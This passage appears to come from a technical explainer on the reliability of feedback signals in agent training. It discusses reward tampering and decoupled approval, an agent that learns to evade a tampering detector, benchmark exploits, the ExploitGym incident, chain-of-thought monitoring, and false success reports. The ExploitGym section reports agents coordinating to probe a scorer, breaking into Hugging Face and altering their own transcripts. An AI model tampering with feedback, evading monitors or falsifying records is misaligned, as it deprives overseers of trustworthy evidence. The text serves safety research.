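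## Does it matter who produced the feedback and whether the agent could alter it?

Agents produce much of the evidence their feedback depends on. An overseer who sees the wrong web page open can correct a careless approval, but only if the screenshot is genuine. In the kettle task, the agent writes the order, the closing message and most of the transcript, so even a well-timed judgement can be wrong because it relies on evidence the agent produced.

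### The five channels compared

The table describes the usual arrangement in the shop, where the agent uses the shop's software but can't edit it. In the last row, the task is to repair that software.

| Channel | What produces the signal | Evidence | Can the agent write to the evidence? | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal reward | A program or model that checks the finished attempt | The final order and the messages to the customer | Yes, the order through the shop's tools and the messages freely | Rewards every step of a lucky or careless success |
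| Step-level critique | A person or a model | The transcript up to the step, sometimes also what followed | Yes, it wrote most of the transcript | Approves a plausible mistake |
| Tool-call failure signal | The tool or its server | The call and the state of the tool at that moment | Only the call | Gives no warning about a valid call that was the wrong one |
| State diff | A program that compares two snapshots | The database before and after | Only through the shop's tools | Misses useful reads |
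| Regression test | A test program | The behaviour of the changed code | Yes, it wrote the code, and it may be able to reach the test program too | Accepts a wrong patch that the tests don't cover |

Write access is a problem only when it lets the agent change the signal without doing the task. For the state diff, developers can prevent much of this by saving the snapshots it compares where the agent can't reach them. They can't protect the closing message this way, because the agent writes it.

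### Observed facts, inferred facts and judgements

An *observed fact* is something a program reads directly, such as an exit code or a row in the order table. An *inferred fact* is a conclusion about the world drawn from other evidence, such as a description of the order by a model that has read only the transcript. A *judgement* applies a standard, as when a critic calls a cancellation needlessly complicated.

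An exit code of 0 shows that a program ended without reporting an error. If the agent wrote the program, the agent can make it return 0 whatever happened. An inferred state can be wrong even if nobody interfered, but developers can check it against the database where one exists. A judgement is harder to check because two reviewers can agree on the facts and still disagree about what the agent should have done.

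Many signals mix the three. In *Agent World Model*, the language model bases its verdict on both a database comparison and the transcript. Once the training program turns that verdict into a number, nobody can tell from the number alone whether the red kettle was missing or the model misread the transcript.

Directness is a poor guide to how secure a signal is. An agent can easily fake an exit code from a machine it controls, even though that signal is direct. A critique from a reviewer who checks the shop's own records may be mistaken, but the agent can't alter those records.

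### Reward tampering

An agent that adds a special case for £30 and £25 exploits a gap in a test that works as designed. Interfering with the measurement itself, for example by overwriting the recorded test result, is called *reward tampering*.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) ask how developers can train an agent that can influence every channel they use to tell it what they want. In one of their examples, a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction could learn to change the user's preferences until they are easy to satisfy, without altering any software.

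In their model, an overseer gives each action k in state s an approval δ(s, k), which already takes the long-term consequences into account, as in MONA. The agent receives

δ(s, k) + c(s′),

where s′ is the state after the agent has acted and c(s′) is the corruption in that state. Without tampering, c is zero. Ordinary training asks for approval of the action a that the agent has just carried out, so it favours the action with the highest

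δ(s, a) + expected c(s′).

An action that corrupts the feedback strongly enough will therefore win, even if the overseer disapproves of it.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato and colleagues break this link by asking about a different action from the one the agent carries out. One update works like this:

1. The program draws an action a from the agent's policy and then, independently, a second action k for the same state.
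2. The agent carries out a, which leads to the state s′.
3. The overseer rates k, and the program receives the rating, including any corruption.
4. The program uses the rating to change the probability of k.

The change in the weights is

α × (δ(s, k) + c(s′)) × ∇ log π(k | s),

where α sets the size of the update.

Suppose the kettle agent chooses with equal probability between making the exchange, which has an approval of 1, and altering the rating form so that it adds 5 to every score, which has an approval of 0. Under ordinary training, the exchange scores 1 and the tampering scores 5, so the agent learns to tamper. Decoupled approval produces four equally likely cases:

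| Action carried out | Action rated | Approval | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Exchange | 1 | 1 |
| Exchange | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Exchange | 1 | 6 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 0 | 5 |

The exchange now averages 3.5 and tampering averages 2.5. The difference is still 1, as it was without corruption, because tampering raises both actions' scores equally.

The general proof uses the fact that a and k are independent. The corruption depends on a, so its average contribution to the update is

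(average of c(s′)) × (average of ∇ log π(k | s)),

and the second average is zero for the same reason that routine steps cancel in Pernot and Retault's analysis. The corruption still adds noise. In the last row of the table, tampering earns a score of 5, and only the average over many updates corrects this.

### Tampering in a simulated world

The experiments took place in REALab, a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks represents the feedback, so an agent can change its feedback by moving a block. In the main task, the agent had to collect small apples worth 1 each and then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

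| Training | Episodes with tampering (%) | Average return on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78 | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84 | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18 | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6 | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6 | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from tampering, so its 6% tampering rate presumably comes from bumping into the blocks. Decoupled approval reduced tampering to the same level. A second version, based on the Q-learning algorithm, reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

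Most of the drop from 78% came before decoupling, when training switched to approval and stopped passing later rewards back to earlier steps. The agent in the third row no longer went looking for the blocks, but it still used them when it came across them on the way to the apples. Decoupling removed the incentive to do that as well. MONA blocks the same kind of planning but has the same weakness as approval without decoupling, since a single action can still improve its own score.

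The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's shutdown. An agent penalised for detected tampering learns to avoid detection if it can find a way. Decoupled approval, by contrast, doesn't require the overseer to recognise tampering.

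The results are averages of only two training runs, although the runs differed little except under ordinary reinforcement learning. The approval came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards, so the experiment assumed an accurate overseer.

### What decoupled approval assumes

The proof requires that tampering change all ratings by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action may raise only its own rating. Suppose that altering the form adds 5 to the rating only when the overseer is rating the alteration itself. If the agent tampers with probability q, tampering gets an average rating of 5q and the exchange gets an average of 1, so tampering is rated higher once q exceeds 20%. Training still pushes an agent that starts below that level towards the exchange. This fits Uesato and colleagues' suspicion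 that the method can work under weaker assumptions if such actions are rare.

Language-model agents can raise their own ratings more easily than agents that push blocks, because the overseer reads what they write. A misleading justification can earn a proposal a high rating without the agent carrying anything out, and decoupling does nothing to prevent this.

An action that the agent doesn't carry out has no consequences to inspect. Decoupled approval is therefore a form of early judgement, which is harder for the overseer, who has to imagine what the action would have done. A program could run the action in a copy of the environment, but the action could then corrupt the evidence in the copy.

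PRO-CUA has a similar structure but a different purpose. The agent doesn't carry out the candidate actions, so no candidate can raise its own score through its effects. If an earlier action had raised every verdict in the group by the same amount, GRPO would also cancel that increase. But if that action had turned every verdict into "correct", the agent would learn nothing from the group.

### Benchmarks that trust the agent's environment

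Coding and computer-use agents often work in the same environment that the grader later reads. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the resulting weaknesses with BenchJack, an automated auditor that tries to score highly on a benchmark without doing its tasks. The auditor may use only information and actions available to an agent during a normal run.

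The auditor found a working exploit for each of ten popular agent benchmarks, and on nine of them the exploit earned a near-perfect score without solving a single task. In SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE and OSWorld, the main flaw was at least partly that the grader trusted output the agent could influence. In Terminal-Bench and SkillsBench, it was poor separation between agent and grader. The auditor reported 219 flaws in total, but many affected only one task, so these six benchmarks are better evidence of the danger than the total.

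These figures describe what an attacker can achieve, not what agents usually do. They still matter for training, because an agent that makes thousands of attempts in such an environment may find an exploit by chance, and the reward will then reinforce it. This flaw also differs from incomplete tests that accept a wrong patch, because adding more tests doesn't help if the agent can change the results the grader reads.

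Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent patch the benchmarks. On four benchmarks with better basic designs, repeated rounds of attacking and patching reduced the share of exploitable tasks to below 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. On others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the patches stopped the original exploit, but the auditor soon found new ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers have to redesign a benchmark if the agent and the grader run in the same process. A result of zero shows only that this auditor found no more exploits. The auditor and the patching agent both ran on Claude Code, so they may have overlooked the same problems.

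### Agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, communicated on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

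The agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible by mistake. ImpossibleBench and *EvilGenie* also found more cheating on faulty tasks, but there each agent targeted its own task's tests, for instance by editing them or fitting its code to them. The agents in the ExploitGym case looked for a general way to deceive the scorer that would work on any task.

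Many of the agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained each answer. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had not implemented this check. The agents researched ways to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Agents have a reason to falsify their transcripts if they expect a grader to read them, whether or not it does.

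METR worked from about 1,300 very long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Its datasets also missed a small part of the activity. The incident happened during an evaluation, so it shows what these agents did to influence a score, but not how they learned to do it.

### Why OpenAI hides the reasoning from graders

Many models write out their reasoning, known as the *chain of thought*, before acting, and this could be useful evidence for a grader. *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a language model reading the agent's reasoning can be far better at catching reward hacking in coding tasks than one that sees only actions and outputs. The monitoring model can be weaker than the agent.

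OpenAI nevertheless wants to keep this evidence out of the reward. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, sets out initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. One of them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitors that read it. OpenAI says elsewhere that such monitoring works only while the reasoning stays informative and legible, so it aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning.

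Suppose the kettle agent writes "I'll just tell the customer it's done" in its hidden reasoning, then makes that false report. If a grader reads the sentence and deducts points, both the false report and the sentence become less likely. If the agent stops writing the sentence but keeps making false reports, the developers have lost their best warning. The hidden reasoning therefore works like a held-out test, and it can become less reliable in the same way if developers repeatedly choose between training runs based on what a monitor finds in it.

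Under this rule, the grader will miss some cheating that the reasoning would have exposed. Developers can catch some of it from the agent's actions, as the Qwen Team does with its behaviour monitor.

Following the rule has proved difficult. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function while Claude Mythos was being trained. The same error affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI made a similar mistake with some of its recent models and examined whether it had made their reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states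 that the company now evaluates during training how well monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

### Dependence without tampering

An agent can affect its feedback without interfering with the grader. The simplest case is a judge that reads only the agent's own summary. Suppose that of eight attempts at the kettle exchange, two succeed, five falsely claim success, and one admits failure. The judge accepts all seven claims of success, so GRPO gives each of them an advantage of +0.38 and the honest admission −2.65. This can happen without deliberate deception, because training favours whatever the agent writes when it claims success. If the judge also reads the order table, the five false claims and the honest admission all score 0, so admitting failure is no longer penalised relative to falsely claiming success, but it still isn't rewarded.

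A critic from the same model family as the agent may make the same mistakes and so fail to flag them. Suppose the agent picks the wrong kettle size in 20% of attempts. If the critic misses one in ten of these errors, 2% of all attempts contain an unflagged wrong size. If it misreads the product record in the same way as the agent and misses six in ten, the figure is 12%. A benchmark based on other models' mistakes might not reveal this difference, so developers need to test the critic on errors made by the agent they are training.

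Self-distillation shows that a critic with the same origins as the agent can still be useful, because new evidence can make up for its lack of independence. A critic from another model family isn't guaranteed to be independent, since it may have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

Filters create a third kind of dependence by removing evidence before training. Cursor's model learned to make invalid calls because the training program had discarded the examples containing them. Similarly, if a developer dropped every attempt whose failure *Agent World Model* attributes to the environment, an agent could escape penalties by provoking environment errors. Dropping attempts after random server failures only wastes data, as long as the agent can't influence when the server fails.

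Filters also shape datasets of successful examples. In *Davinci-Tool*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a 30-billion-parameter agent on 30,395 verified rollouts. For part of this dataset, they discard explorations that failed or lacked usable evidence of an outcome. This makes sense for imitation, because a model shouldn't copy failures, but it tilts the data towards outcomes that the exploring agent could reach and a program could check. It may also leave out examples of recovering from errors, which matter because imitating correct calls left one model in AgentRobustBench almost unable to continue after an error.

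### What a feedback record should contain

Yuan and colleagues store each example with its evidence. Each record contains a starting state that a program can restore, every action and the tool's reply, the resulting state, and the result of an executable check.

For existing software, an agent first explores and the program records what it achieved. A language model then writes a request for that outcome, the program restores the starting state, and an agent carries out the request. The program accepts this second rollout only if its outcome matches the recorded one, apart from irrelevant details that change from run to run. The agent gets a guide based on the exploration during this rollout, and the program removes the guide from the training text. Like the hint with item 4471, this could teach the model to use an item number without looking it up. A further check compares each call's arguments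 with what the tools returned, which should catch many such cases.

The restorable state also lets researchers test whether a decision caused the result. Yuan and colleagues return to selected points in a rollout, sample alternative decisions from the same state and let each one continue. They use the verified outcomes to decide which decision to prefer, and the update applies only to the messages where the attempts diverge. This second stage of training raised the score on τ²-bench from 85.1 to 88.2.

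A single comparison can still mislead, because chance affects the rest of the attempt. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time after choosing the right kettle and 60% of the time after a poor choice, and each choice is continued once, only the right choice succeeds in 36% of comparisons and only the poor one in 6%. The rest are ties, so the poor choice comes out ahead in one in seven of the comparisons that aren't tied.

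Reinforcement learning with GRPO requires additional entries, because the same verdict can produce different updates:

| Entry in the record | What it makes possible to trace |
|---|---|
| Starting state and available tools | Whether "search variants" really didn't exist at the time |
| Version of the agent, its messages and the raw tool results | Whether an error message came from the tool or from the agent's account of it |
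| Version, instructions and raw verdict of the grader | Whether a score changed because the grader changed |
| Everything the grader read | Whether the reward acted on the chain of thought |
| Write access to that evidence | Whether the agent could have altered it |
| Scores of the other rollouts in the group | Why the exchange received +1.73 and not 0, as it would have if all eight attempts had succeeded |
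| Final advantages and the tokens that received them | Whether a penalty for one call also reached the rest of the rollout |
| Excluded attempts and the reasons | Which failures never reached the update |

### What a record cannot establish

A complete record can show that the checker accepted a rollout, but not that it tested for the right thing. This is a particular concern when a language model builds the environment, the tasks and the checks, as one does for 16,571 of the 30,395 rollouts from Yuan and colleagues, who acknowledge that synthesised environments may inherit their generator's assumptions. If the generator treats any red kettle as acceptable, the task and the check can be consistent with each other and both be wrong about what a customer wants.

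OpenAI's guidelines recommend storing transcripts where nobody can change them afterwards, for instance in write-once storage. This prevents later edits, but an entry can already be false when it is stored. Some of the altered transcripts in the ExploitGym incident showed a different command from the one that had run. A logging program therefore has to record the commands that actually run, from a place the agent can't reach, instead of relying on what the agent displays.

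An accurate record lets developers trace an update to its feedback, but tracing a later habit to an update is harder. The record may show that training reinforced the call to the missing tool in rollout A. If the agent still makes such calls a month later, the cause could be that update or any of the thousands of others that have changed its weights. To find out whether that feedback was responsible, developers would have to repeat the training without it and compare the two agents, preferably with several runs of each.
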